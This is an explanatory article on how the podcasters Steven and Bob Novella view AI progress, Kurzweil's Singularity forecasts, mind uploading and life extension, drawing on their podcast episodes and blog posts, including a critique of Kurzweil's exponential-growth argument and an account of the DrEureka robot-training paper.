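# Steven and Bob Novella on AI, the Singularity and transhumanism

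## Who are Steven and Bob Novella, and what is the Singularity?

Steven and Bob Novella are American brothers who co-host The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe (SGU), a weekly podcast about science and critical thinking that also covers AI. People often describe Bob as the techno-optimist of the pair and Steven as more cautious about how far and how fast AI will advance. That contrast reflects an older argument about the Singularity, a predicted period in which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee.

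SGU began in May 2005. Each week a panel, who call themselves the Rogues, discuss science news, critique dubious claims and often interview a guest. Steven hosts and produces the show. Bob and a third brother, Jay, have been on the panel from the start, and Bob has a short recurring segment called "Quickie with Bob". Cara Santa Maria, a science communicator, joined in 2015, and Evan Bernstein, another original member, left in June 2026.

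Steven is a clinical neurologist at the Yale School of Medicine. According to *Steven Novella*, The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe's biography of its host, he also writes NeuroLogicaBlog, which covers neuroscience and science generally, and contributes to the blog Science-Based Medicine every Wednesday. His work in neurology is relevant because most arguments about human-level AI rely partly on a claim about what brains do.

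The brothers worked together in organised skepticism before they started the podcast. Bob Novella (2015), in *Meet One of the Rogues from the SGU*, recalled that in the mid-1990s they noticed that the magazine *Skeptical Inquirer* listed no local group for Connecticut. They started a group there, with a quarterly newsletter, and it soon grew into the New England Skeptical Society, with chapters across the region. Steven is its president and Bob its vice-president. Bob's one piece of advice to fellow skeptics in that interview was to scrutinise "our own sacred cows", which he thought much harder than examining other people's.

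"Techno-optimist" is best taken as shorthand for Bob's outlook, not as a position he has endorsed. The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe's *Robert Novella*, his biography on the show's website, mentions a special fascination with nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and human augmentation (and, in the same sentence, with the human capacity for self-deception), but fascination isn't optimism. The term is also vague. John Danaher's *Techno-Optimism* treats it as a family of stances, some weak and some strong, which share the view that technology plays a key role in making things turn out well. A techno-optimist can still think human-level AI is a century away, and someone who expects it in three years may dread it. The label is therefore a poor guide to when someone expects the Singularity, which is a large part of what people argue about.

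### AGI, the Singularity and transhumanism

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across the full range of intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of why people disagree about AGI, use the term loosely for AI that matches or surpasses human-level intelligence across a range of tasks. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who did most to popularise the Singularity, sets a higher standard, which no human meets. In an interview in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), he defined AGI as a system that can do what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time. Any forecast of AGI therefore depends on the definition, because a system could meet the looser one years before it met Kurzweil's.

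The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics. By a colleague's account, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke in the mid-twentieth century of ever-faster progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author, gave the idea its modern form in 1983. Ten years later, in a paper for NASA, he named three forces that would bring it about: the steady acceleration of technology, an "intelligence explosion", and rivalry, since nobody would want to come second in building a superintelligent machine. In Preposterous Universe's *The Coming Transition in How Humanity Lives* (2024), the physicist Sean Carroll explains the explosion as runaway feedback that starts when an AI becomes smart enough to design a smarter AI, which can then do the same.

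Kurzweil instead defines the Singularity as the point at which people merge with AI and become, in his phrase, "a million times smarter", a condition we can't picture today, just as we can't see inside a singularity in physics. Fisher and Severini cite a count of nine overlapping theories of the Singularity, so it is worth asking which one a person is accepting or rejecting.

Kurzweil's vision of the Singularity is transhumanist. Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to go beyond the limits of human bodies and minds. One transhumanist hope is "longevity escape velocity", the point at which a year of medical progress adds a full year to a person's life expectancy. In Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil expected this between 2029 and 2035. Another hope is mind uploading, the proposed copying or transfer of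 a person's mind to a computer. Uploading goes further than the merger Kurzweil described in 2025, in which people keep their biological brains and gain an artificial part that they can't tell from the rest.

### Kurzweil's dates and the argument from doubling

Kurzweil's dates are 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. He first gave the 2029 date in 1999. As he remembers it, Stanford then held a conference to examine the prediction, and the experts agreed that computers would reach human-level intelligence but thought it would take about a hundred years. In June 2024 he told Science Friday that machines would probably pass the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to be taken for a person) before 2029, but he kept both dates. He repeated them in 2025, telling TWiT that 2029 had become "one of the more conservative predictions". He also pointed to his record, counting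 86% of 147 predictions he made in 1999 about the year 2009 as correct to within a year.

The reasoning starts from a graph of how many calculations per second a dollar buys, after inflation. The scale is logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the quantity by the same amount and steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. In 1939 an early computer, the Zuse 2, performed 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar. By Kurzweil's 2025 figures, a recent Nvidia chip performs half a trillion. That is an increase of roughly 75 quadrillion times, or about 56 doublings, one every eighteen months.

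Moore's Law, the observation that microchips improve exponentially, covers only the later part of that line. The earlier points come from relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and the trend continued through each change of hardware. Kurzweil calls the general pattern the "law of accelerating returns". Any single technology follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a plateau. A successor then builds on it, and the successive S-curves, each steeper than the last, add up to exponential growth. Kurzweil estimated that matching a human being would take about a trillion calculations per second, and he used the line to project that computers would reach that speed in 2029.

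Kurzweil's prediction assumes that the trend in computing will continue and that cheap computing will lead to general ability. He called computing power "a necessary capability" and expects better software to supply the rest.

A simple example shows how much depends on the first bet. If a dollar buys one unit of computing in 2025, how many units will it buy in 2045?

| Trend after 2025 | Doublings by 2045 | Computing per dollar in 2045 |
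| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles every year (Kurzweil's 2024 figure for cloud computing) | 20 | about 1,000,000 |
| Doubles every eighteen months (the average since 1939) | 13.3 | about 10,000 |
| Doubles every two years | 10 | about 1,000 |
| Doubles every year until 2030, then stops | 5 | 32 |

At the yearly pace, half of the rise comes in the final year. At the two-year pace, the rise still reaches a millionfold, but not until 2065. Nobody living through 2025 to 2030 could tell from the graph alone whether they were in the top row or the bottom row.

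Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose early data Kurzweil used in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, has made much the same objection for years. Modis argues that growth under competition runs into limits, so Kurzweil may be looking at the middle of one very large S-curve. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long growth will take to level off. Modis has himself predicted a plateau too early. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72%, but Fisher and Severini put American use at about 92% and still rising. The historian Henry Adams made the opposite mistake as early as 1909, when he extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and concluded that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

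Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which suggested that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so each new advance takes more effort than the one before. Progress can keep up if research effort grows faster than its productivity falls. Vinge's intelligence explosion would contribute to that growth, since AI that does research adds to the effort.

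Kurzweil claims that his law fits the past well, and he also treats it as proof that the Singularity is inevitable and coming soon, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes in a critical discussion. The graph doesn't prove that, though it is decent evidence for expecting more cheap computing in the next few years. The evidence gets weaker the further ahead one projects.

### Three questions that people run together

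Fisher and Severini, who study politics, not machine learning, think the dispute over AGI has less to do with technical detail than with beliefs about history and technological change. They distinguish three questions.

One question is whether a non-biological intelligence is possible, and whether we could know that we had built one. Philosophers such as John Searle and Colin McGinn have doubted that it is possible, because intelligence came out of biological evolution and may depend on something peculiar to it. If they are right, more computing power per dollar will not produce one. Recognising one is a separate difficulty. Kurzweil expected people to disagree for about five years over whether machines had passed the Turing test, and he complains that people stop being impressed by a skill as soon as a computer has it, as they did with chess.

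Fisher and Severini also ask what time frames suit technological predictions. Kurzweil extends his curve back to the Big Bang and forward past 2045. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited an analysis of AI's effects to the next ten years and was skeptical of longer-range forecasts. Someone who shares that skepticism declines to give a date for the Singularity at all, rather than giving a later one than Kurzweil's.

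Fisher and Severini picture the course of technology as a race between bottlenecks and innovations. If bottlenecks multiply faster than people can overcome them, technology stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress stays roughly steady. If innovations outpace bottlenecks, each one making the next easier, progress accelerates and the Singularity becomes a real possibility.

Two people can agree on the first question and disagree on the others. Suppose both think that the brain is a physical thing and that a machine could in principle do whatever it does. One extends the curve to 2045, while the other thinks twenty-year forecasts are worthless or expects the curve to flatten. A listener would probably call the first an optimist and the second a skeptic, and miss that they agree about whether the thing can be done. Likewise, if either Novella brother says human-level AI is possible, that is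 no evidence about when he expects it.

Fisher and Severini then say that none of the three questions can be proved scientifically. This seems too strong for forecasts that name a year. Nobody can prove in advance that the trend will continue, but 2029 is close, and Kurzweil has said what he expects to see by then.

### The evidence for what the brothers think

The brothers have made most of their comments about AI on a show with more than a thousand episodes. Anyone who wants to search those episodes depends on SGUTranscripts, a wiki that volunteers maintain. As of mid-2026, most episodes from 2014 to 2021 and all episodes from 21 February 2026 onwards had no finished transcript. Editors had marked only one of the episodes since March 2014 as proofread. The long discussion of AI in episode 984, from 18 May 2024, has a complete but unproofread transcript.

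The wiki had no transcripts of two later episodes that are relevant here, but their show notes appear in an app listing for The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe's *The Skeptics Guide #1063* (2025). The 2 May 2026 episode had news items on "Evolvable AI" and longevity escape velocity. The 9 May episode covered Richard Dawkins's view that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are conscious.

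Misidentified speakers are a bigger worry than missing words when comparing the brothers, because a sentence can be transcribed accurately and still appear under the wrong Novella's name. A fan-made program drafted many of the recent transcripts. Its maker, mheguy, explains in *transcription-bot* that it turned the audio into text, split the text wherever the voice changed, and matched each stretch against stored voiceprints. SGUTranscripts' *Template:Transcription-bot* warns that the words should be highly accurate but that "speakers are frequently misidentified". Human transcribers also misidentify speakers, which is one reason SGUTranscripts' *Help:How to Contribute* asks a second person to check each page against the audio. The help page lists 451 pages that still need that check and 537 that need transcribing. The program's maker later discontinued it and archived the code on 28 February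 2026, about when the transcripts stop.

Most of the written record is by Steven. Science-Based Medicine's *All posts by Steven Novella* describes his NeuroLogicaBlog as a daily blog, and several of its posts deal with Kurzweil. Bob has written articles for skeptical publications and blogged for the show's Rogues Gallery, and he co-wrote a 2022 book on the future of technology with Steven and Jay. Because the book was written jointly, it doesn't show which brother held which view, and Steven's posts can't be taken as Bob's opinion. Where Steven has a dated position and Bob has none, probably nobody wrote Bob's down.

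## What have the brothers said about the Singularity and transhumanism?

Bob's fullest remarks on the Singularity and transhumanism come from one podcast episode in July 2007, in which he and Steven discussed uploading and very long lives. Steven had written about uploading four months earlier, so their views on it can be compared fairly directly. Most of the later statements are Steven's alone.

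### Would an upload be you?

Steven wrote in NeuroLogica Blog's *Digital Immortality* (2007) that "we are our brains", meaning the wiring and the processes as well as the information. He saw no scientific reason why a computer with the right structure couldn't be conscious. But copying a person's information into that computer would only make a second mind that believed it was the first, and if the procedure destroyed the brain, the person would be dead. He called this the problem of continuity.

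Some people propose to get round it by replacing the brain with artificial parts a little at a time. Steven wasn't convinced, since this might just swap the person for a copy slowly. His own proposal leaves the brain alone and adds to it. Doctors can put one hemisphere of the brain to sleep with drugs, and the patient stays awake and aware, missing only what the sleeping half does. When both halves are awake, thick bundles of nerve fibres join them so closely that we experience a single mind. Steven imagined joining an artificial brain to a biological one in the same way:

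1. The artificial brain reads the biological brain's activity and gradually learns to reproduce its functions and memories.
2. The person begins to think with both, and notices a better memory and quicker thoughts.
3. The artificial part comes to have perhaps a thousand times the capacity of the original, which now contributes about 0.1% of the whole.
4. The biological brain dies, and the person hardly notices.

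He expected something like this late this century or early next century, somewhat later than Kurzweil, whose estimate he gave as 40 to 50 years.

A critic would object to step four. The artificial part began by duplicating what the brain did, so the survivor might be just a copy that used to be attached to someone. Steven answers that the two parts had become one mind, as the brain's two hemispheres are. He may be right, but his answer assumes that a close enough connection makes one consciousness out of two, and nobody has tested this with a machine.

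The brothers discussed the same problem on The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe, in *SGU Episode 104* (2007). Their guest, the novelist and essayist Brian Trent, wondered whether people could one day keep digital backups of their minds. Bob said that the pattern was what mattered, and that silicon or "something much more exotic" could carry it. Steven objected that a person is a combination of the pattern and the hardware, and asked whether consciousness could move to another medium without losing continuity.

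Bob agreed that continuity was "a key concern". A duplicate would not comfort him if someone then destroyed the biological leftovers, because "That residue is me." He liked the idea of the brain slowly changing into something hardier, with no moment at which he existed twice or not at all. Steven agreed there would be a hybrid period in which the digital part came to predominate, "but at every point it's still you".

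The disagreement didn't last long. Bob at first sounded as if only the pattern mattered, but someone who believed that would have no reason to mind being copied and destroyed. However, Bob's slow metamorphosis sounds a lot like the gradual replacement that Steven had doubted in March, and Steven didn't repeat the doubt on air, so they may have been agreeing about different procedures.

Steven returned to the subject in NeuroLogica Blog's *The Continuity Problem* (2013), partly to answer people who say we lose continuity every night when we sleep. He replied that sleep and anaesthesia interrupt the stream of consciousness but leave the brain physically in place, and that physical continuity is the kind that matters. He would never step into a *Star Trek* transporter, which takes a person apart and builds a duplicate elsewhere, but he would accept a neural implant that augmented his brain.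 He also predicted that people would create fully conscious AI and then merge with it.

Steven added that change is fine "as long as it's an unbroken chain". By that test, replacing the brain in small enough steps would seem fine too, which is close to what Bob wanted in 2007.

### Living for thousands of years

Much of the conversation with Trent on The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe was about life extension. Steven distinguished what is good for a person from what is good for a civilisation. If new ideas win only when the defenders of old ones die, very long lives would slow science. He thought the problem was partly neurological, because an ageing brain loses neurons and some of its ability to form new pathways.

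Bob replied that this "seems like a form of pathology to me, Steve". He said that anyone able to extend life indefinitely would fix it along with everything else, and that he would make himself biologically 25, not 50. Rigid minds and overpopulation, he said, were "not deal killers for me in any way". Steven agreed, and added that people who had lived for 500 or 1,000 years would be a living history and perhaps a source of wisdom.

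Both brothers thought society could cope with very long lives, Steven through social changes and Bob through technology. Steven said people might treat a career or a marriage as a fifty-year commitment, and society might even force someone who had been a geologist for a century to make way for others. When their co-host Rebecca Watson asked how a 500-year-old would manage so many memories, Bob said that forgetting was "absolutely crucial", but that augmented people could move memories to an external drive and watch a favourite film as if for the first time.

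Bob also thought "immortality" was a misnomer. He cited estimates that a person who didn't age would live between 1,200 and 5,000 years before a catastrophe killed them. If those are averages and the danger stays constant, they imply a yearly risk of death between 1 in 1,200 and 1 in 5,000. Half of such people would be dead after roughly 830 years at the higher risk, or 3,500 at the lower. Bob suggested that scattering a thousand copies of one's mind could greatly extend that lifespan, but this is hard to reconcile with his earlier point that a duplicate wouldn't be him.

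Bob saw no necessary conflict between life extension and belief in heaven, since everyone would still die eventually. Steven expected the emotional need for an afterlife to fade once people could live as long as they liked.

They also discussed when a person is truly dead. Bob said it is when nobody could infer the brain's working structure well enough to recover its memories. Steven called that the theoretical limit and said that for now a person is dead once existing technology can't bring them back. Nobody has proofread the transcript, so it may attribute some lines to the wrong speaker. But the speaker who calls ageing of the brain a pathology can't be Steven, because he addresses Steven directly.

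### Steven on Singularity University

In NeuroLogica Blog's *Singularity University* (February 2009), Steven, usually the cautious brother, applauded the opening of a school that Kurzweil was starting, with support from Google and NASA, to focus on nanotechnology, biotechnology and AI. People often accuse skeptics of being against new ideas. Steven thinks this confuses coming up with ideas, which takes imagination and a willingness to be wrong, with accepting them, which takes conservative testing. He argues that ideas "spin off into fantasy land" without testing and that progress stalls without imagination. He would hedge research funding by giving most of the money to likely successes and smaller and smaller shares to more speculative work.

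Steven was much more critical of Kurzweil's attempt to extend his own life. Kurzweil was taking about 230 supplements, and Steven said that good evidence for the regimen was "utterly lacking" and that it probably did more harm than good. He argued that medicine should be more conservative than other sciences because its mistakes hurt people directly.

Steven thought Kurzweil was essentially right that computers would eventually out-think humans. By Steven's account, Kurzweil expected this by 2050, and Steven thought he might be off by "a few decades" at most, which would mean around 2080 at the latest.

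An addendum to the post partly explains this. The Blue Brain project had simulated a slice of rat cortex with about 10,000 neurons and 30 million connections. Its scientists hoped to start simulating an entire brain within a few years, which Steven thought "overly optimistic" based on computing power alone. A rough calculation supports him. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 8.6 million times as many as the slice, so simulating one would take about 23 doublings of computing power. Starting from 2008, that would take until about 2031 if computing power doubles every year, or about 2043 if it doubles every eighteen months. This assumes that computing power is the only obstacle. Steven named another obstacle, which was that nobody knew the brain's connections precisely enough. This became his main argument against Kurzweil the following year.

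In September 2009 the podcast interviewed Michael Vassar, president of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, about the institute's upcoming Singularity Summit, where Kurzweil was to speak. The transcript in The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe's *SGU Episode 218* (2009) covers only the first few exchanges, all between Steven and Vassar, so it doesn't show what Bob thought.

### The dispute between Kurzweil and Myers

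Kurzweil's talk at the next year's summit started a public argument. The press reported him as saying that scientists would reverse-engineer the brain by 2020, meaning that they would understand it well enough to model it in a computer. PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, attacked the claim in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* and compared Kurzweil to the New Age author Deepak Chopra. Kurzweil answered that he had said two decades, not one, and had meant only the brain's basic principles of operation. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers (2010) replied that he objected to Kurzweil giving no reason for any date beyond a vague appeal to exponential growth, and that the timescale had never been the issue.

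In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (NeuroLogica Blog, 2010), Steven accepted much of Kurzweil's position. Researchers were already modelling parts of the brain, and he thought they would eventually succeed, "even to the point of being able to make an artificial brain". He also accepted that some technologies improve exponentially and surprise people who expect steady progress. Kurzweil's example was the Human Genome Project, which started slowly and finished years early.

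Steven first objected that the genome is a favourable case. Decoding the last tenth of it was no harder than decoding the first, so faster machines led directly to faster progress. Other problems get harder as work proceeds. Steven gave what he called a symbolic example, a technology in which each 1% improvement is ten times as difficult as the one before. If the tools double in power every eighteen months, they take about five years, or 3.3 doublings, to become ten times as powerful. Exponential growth in computing would then produce only steady progress of 1% every five years.

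For a real example he chose speech recognition, Kurzweil's own field, where he saw diminishing returns in accuracy. The example now looks weak, because software has since drafted many of the transcripts of Steven's podcast. The general point still holds, since some problems do get harder as one approaches a solution, but it is difficult to tell during a slowdown whether it will last.

The rest of the argument was about how complicated the brain is. Kurzweil estimated that the human genome, with its repetitions compressed, holds about 50 million bytes of information. The genome builds the brain, so he concluded that this figure limits how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. He and Myers agreed that nobody could read the brain's design off the genome; Kurzweil was only arguing about how much information the design contains.

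Steven replied that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. Genes supply rules for growth, and the growth depends on input. The visual cortex needs visual input, the motor system needs to work against gravity, and the language areas need exposure to language. This input adds information that is not in the genome.

Kurzweil also argued that the brain's structure is repetitive. He described a module of four types of neurons that occurs about ten billion times in the cerebellum, and a more complex one that occurs about a billion times in the cortex. Steven agreed that there are repeated modules but said each has its own meaningful pattern of connections. Scientists had made the most progress with areas such as the primary visual cortex, where neurons form a simple map of the visual field, and Steven called this the "lowest hanging fruit". Nobody knew how a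 pattern of connections amounts to a word, with its spelling, sound and meaning, or even how complex that problem was, so he called predicting when someone would solve it "utter folly".

He agreed more with Myers, though he found him too harsh, and "would not hazard a guess as to when" there would be an artificial brain. A year and a half earlier, he had been willing to give an estimate of within a few decades of 2050. He may have become more cautious, or the later question may have been narrower, since a computer could out-think people without being a model of a brain.

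### Does AI need a model of the brain?

That possibility limits how much the 2010 argument can show. Steven's objections are strong against the forecast that scientists would reverse-engineer the brain by about 2030. They are much less relevant to when AGI will arrive, because he assumed that it would come from understanding the brain first. Developers of large language models made rapid progress without a working model of the brain.

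Those systems partly support both sides of the genome argument. The program that defines and trains a language model is short compared with the finished model, as Kurzweil would expect of a learning system. But most of what the model can do comes from billions of numbers set during training on text, so the size of the program is a poor guide to the complexity of the result, which was Steven's point about genes and experience. Steven was also right that the result would be very hard to understand. Developers can't explain what most of the numbers do, but they didn't need to in order to build something useful.

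Steven returned to the brain-first route in July 2014, when he discussed the Human Brain Project in *SGU Episode 471* of The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe. The project was a ten-year, €1.2 billion European plan to build a computer model of the human brain, and 180 leading neuroscientists had threatened to boycott it in an open letter. Steven agreed with them that it was premature, because it funded computing before neuroscientists knew enough about the brain to model it. He wanted modelling and brain research to advance together so that each could correct the other.

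In that discussion, a speaker marked "B" cited AI as an earlier case of hype that ended in disappointment, and added that scientists need some hype to get funding. These remarks sound like something Bob might say, but the transcript also uses "B" in places for the guest, Banachek, so it isn't safe to credit Bob with them.

### The 2022 book

The brothers' book *The Skeptics' Guide to the Future* (2022), credited to Steven "with" Bob and Jay, discusses how to judge such forecasts. Publishers Weekly's review quotes their view that predictions "are really just reflections of the present".

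Steven described the method behind his book *The Skeptics’ Guide to the Future* (2022) in a blog post announcing it. He and his co-authors looked at how past futurists went wrong and drew up a list of "futurism fallacies". A common one is to assume that a current trend will continue indefinitely, even though new inventions, changing priorities and cultural shifts keep altering the course of history. This is an obvious problem for Kurzweil's curve. Yet Steven also wrote that technology will keep advancing and that the pace is accelerating, so he accepted the direction of the curve but distrusted precise predictions based on it.

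He compared predicting technology to predicting the weather, which nobody can forecast in detail far ahead, although people can make broad predictions about the climate. The authors therefore sorted technologies by how far along they are. Steven listed AI and genetic engineering among the emerging technologies most likely to have a profound effect, and robotics among the established ones that would spread into new uses. The authors also gave opinions on whether technologies that exist only as concepts would ever work. Steven doubted that anyone would build a space elevator on Earth.

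Broad predictions are safer partly because they are harder to get wrong. In 2010 Steven complained that Kurzweil's phrase "basic functions" of the brain was so vague that Kurzweil could declare victory at any point, and "AI will have a profound impact" is somewhat vague too. Steven did better with fusion power, giving rough odds that let people check his judgement later. He thought it unlikely within 20 years, about as likely as not within 50 and almost certain within 100.

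Fusion is also the only subject the brothers disagree about in the announcement. Steven and Bob had been debating whether magnetic confinement, which holds hot fuel with magnets, would beat inertial confinement, which crushes the fuel, usually with lasers. Steven didn't say who backed which. Then a company reported achieving fusion by firing a projectile at a falling target, an approach neither brother had expected.

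## How close do the brothers think AI is to human-level ability?

The brothers' book on the future came out in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By May 2024 both thought AI was improving remarkably fast, though neither said when it would match people. They discussed it in The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe's *SGU Episode 984* (2024), which the panel recorded on 15 May, two days after OpenAI launched GPT-4o.

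### GPT-4o, May 2024

Jay Novella presented the item, and Steven introduced it by telling him to "try really hard not to overhype this". That day Jay and Steven had talked to the model aloud and shown it a photograph of their studio. It recognised the equipment and a monitor full of chat messages, but mistook a man on a screen for one of the hosts. Jay said that most of the rest of his report came from OpenAI. The company claimed that the model was twice as fast as GPT-4, cost half as much and could perceive emotions. It also claimed that developers could connect the model to other software, to send email for example.

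Steven interrupted at that last point because he wanted to know what the model could do now, not what a developer might build with it. Jay had asked whether it could connect to his Gmail account, and the answer was no.

Bob had watched OpenAI's demonstration of GPT-4o and thought the voice was a big improvement, with pauses, changes of tone and giggles. Steven replied that demonstrations always show the best case. When he and Jay tried it, he thought the voice fell in the "uncanny valley", close enough to human to be unsettling. The voices were "weirdly chipper" and had no personality. Bob said, "They'll tweak that." Cara Santa Maria pointed out that earlier systems were too obviously robotic to reach the uncanny valley, and Steven agreed. He called GPT-4o an incremental advance, "not quite a game changer yet".

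He then said that an assistant that did tedious jobs when asked in ordinary language would be a game changer. It would book airline tickets, update his calendar, go through his email for anything important, or find every photograph of Bob from 2020. He thought AI was "very close to that".

This is a good test because anyone can check it. It is also a much lower bar than AGI, since every job on the list is routine.

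Jay was the most insistent about the pace of AI progress. He was sure only that AI was at the start of "a steeper and steeper curve", and he didn't think people were ready for it. He wanted governments around the world to put development "on rails" for safety, though he didn't expect them to.

Bob was amazed by how far language models had come in the two years or so since the panel began talking about them, and Steven agreed that they were on a steep curve. But Bob added that nobody knew whether the acceleration would continue, and that people could only tell in hindsight. He still thought the next ten years, or even five, were "going to be a ride".

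Jay suggested judging AI's prospects by how much companies were spending and how hard they were competing. Bob responded by bringing up the AI winter, when investment attracted by hype falls because the results disappoint. He placed it in the 1960s, but historians usually date the first AI winter to the 1970s and a second to the late 1980s. He said he couldn't imagine "a huge slackening" this time, but that it was "not impossible". Jay replied that they should assume AI would advance quickly and try to prepare for it early.

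I think Bob's point is a good answer to Jay's evidence, since enthusiasm and investment also came before the earlier AI winters. But Jay's advice still holds, because people can sensibly prepare for fast progress without being certain of it.

Nobody has proofread this transcript either, but most of the important lines are safe to attribute. Jay addresses Bob by name just after the remarks on acceleration and again after those on the AI winter, and Cara addresses Steven just before he calls the model an incremental advance. The attribution of the steep curve comment to Steven is less certain, because it is only a few words long and nobody addresses him by name near it.

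### Bob on the robot dog

Later in the episode, Bob reported on DrEureka, a system that uses a language model to help train robots. He began, "I really like this. I love this." A video showed a robot dog walking on a yoga ball while a man led it on a leash. The item shows what excites Bob about AI, and because he gave figures, readers can check how accurately he reported them.

Researchers often train robots by reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries something, gets a grade and adjusts its behaviour to earn a better one. The code that gives the grade is called the reward function. In Bob's example, Jay gets a whole meatball for doing a task quickly and efficiently, but only half if he stepped on one of his children along the way. Deciding how much to reward each outcome is difficult, and experts usually do it by trial and error, which takes a long time.

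DrEureka's predecessor, Eureka, gives that job to a language model. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, show a reward that GPT-4 wrote for a robot hand turning an object:

total reward = 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × spin

The rotation term is highest when the object faces the right way, the distance term rewards keeping the fingertips near the object, and the spin term is a penalty based on how fast the object turns. GPT-4's first draft had only the first two terms, weighted equally. Its revision also scored rotation more strictly. An object misaligned by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 would have earned 0.37 under the first version and 0.22 under the second.

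The system improves its rewards as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and code from the simulator, and writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. A simulated robot trains with each candidate, and a separate measure of success at the task scores the result.
3. A program summarises the training in words and numbers, including how each part of the reward changed over time.
4. GPT-4 uses the summary and the best candidate to write 16 new ones.

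The summary matters because GPT-4 couldn't tell from a score alone why a reward had failed. Ma and colleagues ran five rounds of 16 candidates and repeated the whole search five times for each task, for a total of 400. Bob said the system could run "hundreds of reward functions at the same time", but it reached the hundreds only across many batches of 16.

Bob reported that Eureka's rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Both figures match the paper's summary. The detailed results are a little less impressive. Eureka's rewards did at least as well as the expert-written ones on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in the other. That makes 24 of 29, or 83%, so the reported 83% seems to include ties.

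The 52% doesn't mean that the robots performed 52% better, either. For the first set of tasks, the researchers used a scale on which a robot trained only on the basic measure of success scores 0, and one trained with the expert's reward scores 1. Suppose those two robots earn 10 and 20 points, and Eureka's robot earns 25. On that scale Eureka's robot scores 1.5, which is 50% higher than the expert's 1, although 25 points is only 25% more than 20.

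Bob also said that the researchers described the rewards as "superhuman", whereas the paper's title calls them "human-level". More importantly, he presented the figures as covering both simulation and the move to real robots, but they cover only simulation.

### From simulation to a real robot

A robot that does well in simulation may fall over in the real world, where floors are slippery and motors behave differently from their specifications. Engineers deal with this partly by domain randomization, which means varying the simulated physics during training so that the robot learns to cope with a range of conditions. Bob explained that this is the "DR" in DrEureka. The robot fails outside the laboratory if the range is too narrow, and may never learn the task if it is too wide.

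*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses the language model for this step too. The researchers first train a simulated robot with a reward the model wrote. Then they change one physical property at a time, such as friction, and record the lowest and highest values at which the robot still succeeds. The language model receives those limits, chooses which properties to vary and sets a range for each. Finally, the researchers train new versions of the robot's controller across those ranges and load them onto the real robot with no further training.

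Bob said he couldn't find any solid numbers for how well this worked on real robots, but the paper's introduction has some. On real terrain, the robot dog walked 34% faster and 20% farther than one trained with human-designed settings. A robot hand turned a cube nearly 300% more times in a fixed period than it did with human-designed settings. The dog could stay up on the yoga ball for minutes.

Bob cited the dog's first attempt rather than those numbers, pointing out that it had balanced on the ball with no extra tweaking. The training method does aim for that, but the researchers couldn't tell in simulation which version of each controller would work best, so they kept several and reported both the best and the average result on the real robot. A successful first attempt is therefore weaker evidence than the comparisons.

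Bob also misunderstood the safety feature, or at least made it sound broader than it is, when he described it as making the robot safe for the people around it. The instruction in the paper specifies stable, smooth movement, meant to keep the robot from straining its motors or moving unnaturally. Moving this way might make the robot safer to stand near, but the instruction doesn't teach it to avoid hurting anyone.

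Even so, Bob was right on his main point, that a language model had taken over work that used to require specialists and had done it well. When Cara said it must be demoralising to be a graduate student in that laboratory, he replied that people still had a role, "as of now, anyway".

He predicted that robot training would rely more and more on advances in AI, and that people would see "extraordinary stuff" over the next five or ten years. He expected DrEureka to improve sooner, by learning from real falls and by using cameras as well as sensors in the robot's joints. He also mentioned that some people expected robotics to have its own "ChatGPT moment" within a few years, but he did not fully endorse that prediction.

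Steven later wrote on NeuroLogica Blog about NEO, a humanoid home robot that went on sale in late 2025. He thought $20,000 was a good price and noted that the robot could walk and pick things up. But he asked whether the technology was ready for homes, which are chaotic and full of breakable things, and may include children and pets. He wrote that his robot vacuum cleaner worked because it did only one thing.

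### Steven's worries in 2025 and 2026

By July 2025 Steven placed himself "somewhat in the middle" between people who dismissed AI as hype and people who thought it miraculous. In NeuroLogica Blog's *The Real Risk of AI* (2025), he disagreed with fellow skeptics who saw nothing new in AI. He wrote that machine learning and language models had "clearly turned a corner", and that AI was doing some research work in hours or days that used to take weeks or months. But it also invented scientific references, and he found most of its creative work "derivative dreck".

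He worried that companies would introduce flawed tools too quickly and people would get used to them. AI makes it easy to do a barely passable job, so lazy or greedy people can produce a lot of bad work. Steven had bought artwork for a game he runs and received useless AI-generated pictures. He also cited a US government health report that referred to studies that don't exist, very probably, he thought, because someone had used AI and not checked the results.

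His longest example was a ten-day struggle to move his work phone number to a personal account, which he thought should take twenty minutes. He said the cause was probably an AI system that the company had introduced too quickly, leaving staff unable to see what had gone wrong or correct it. The evidence is thin, since he relied on unnamed insiders and phone companies caused similar delays before 2022 without AI. His more general point is stronger. He argued that a tool that experts can inspect and override is much safer than one that replaces their judgement.

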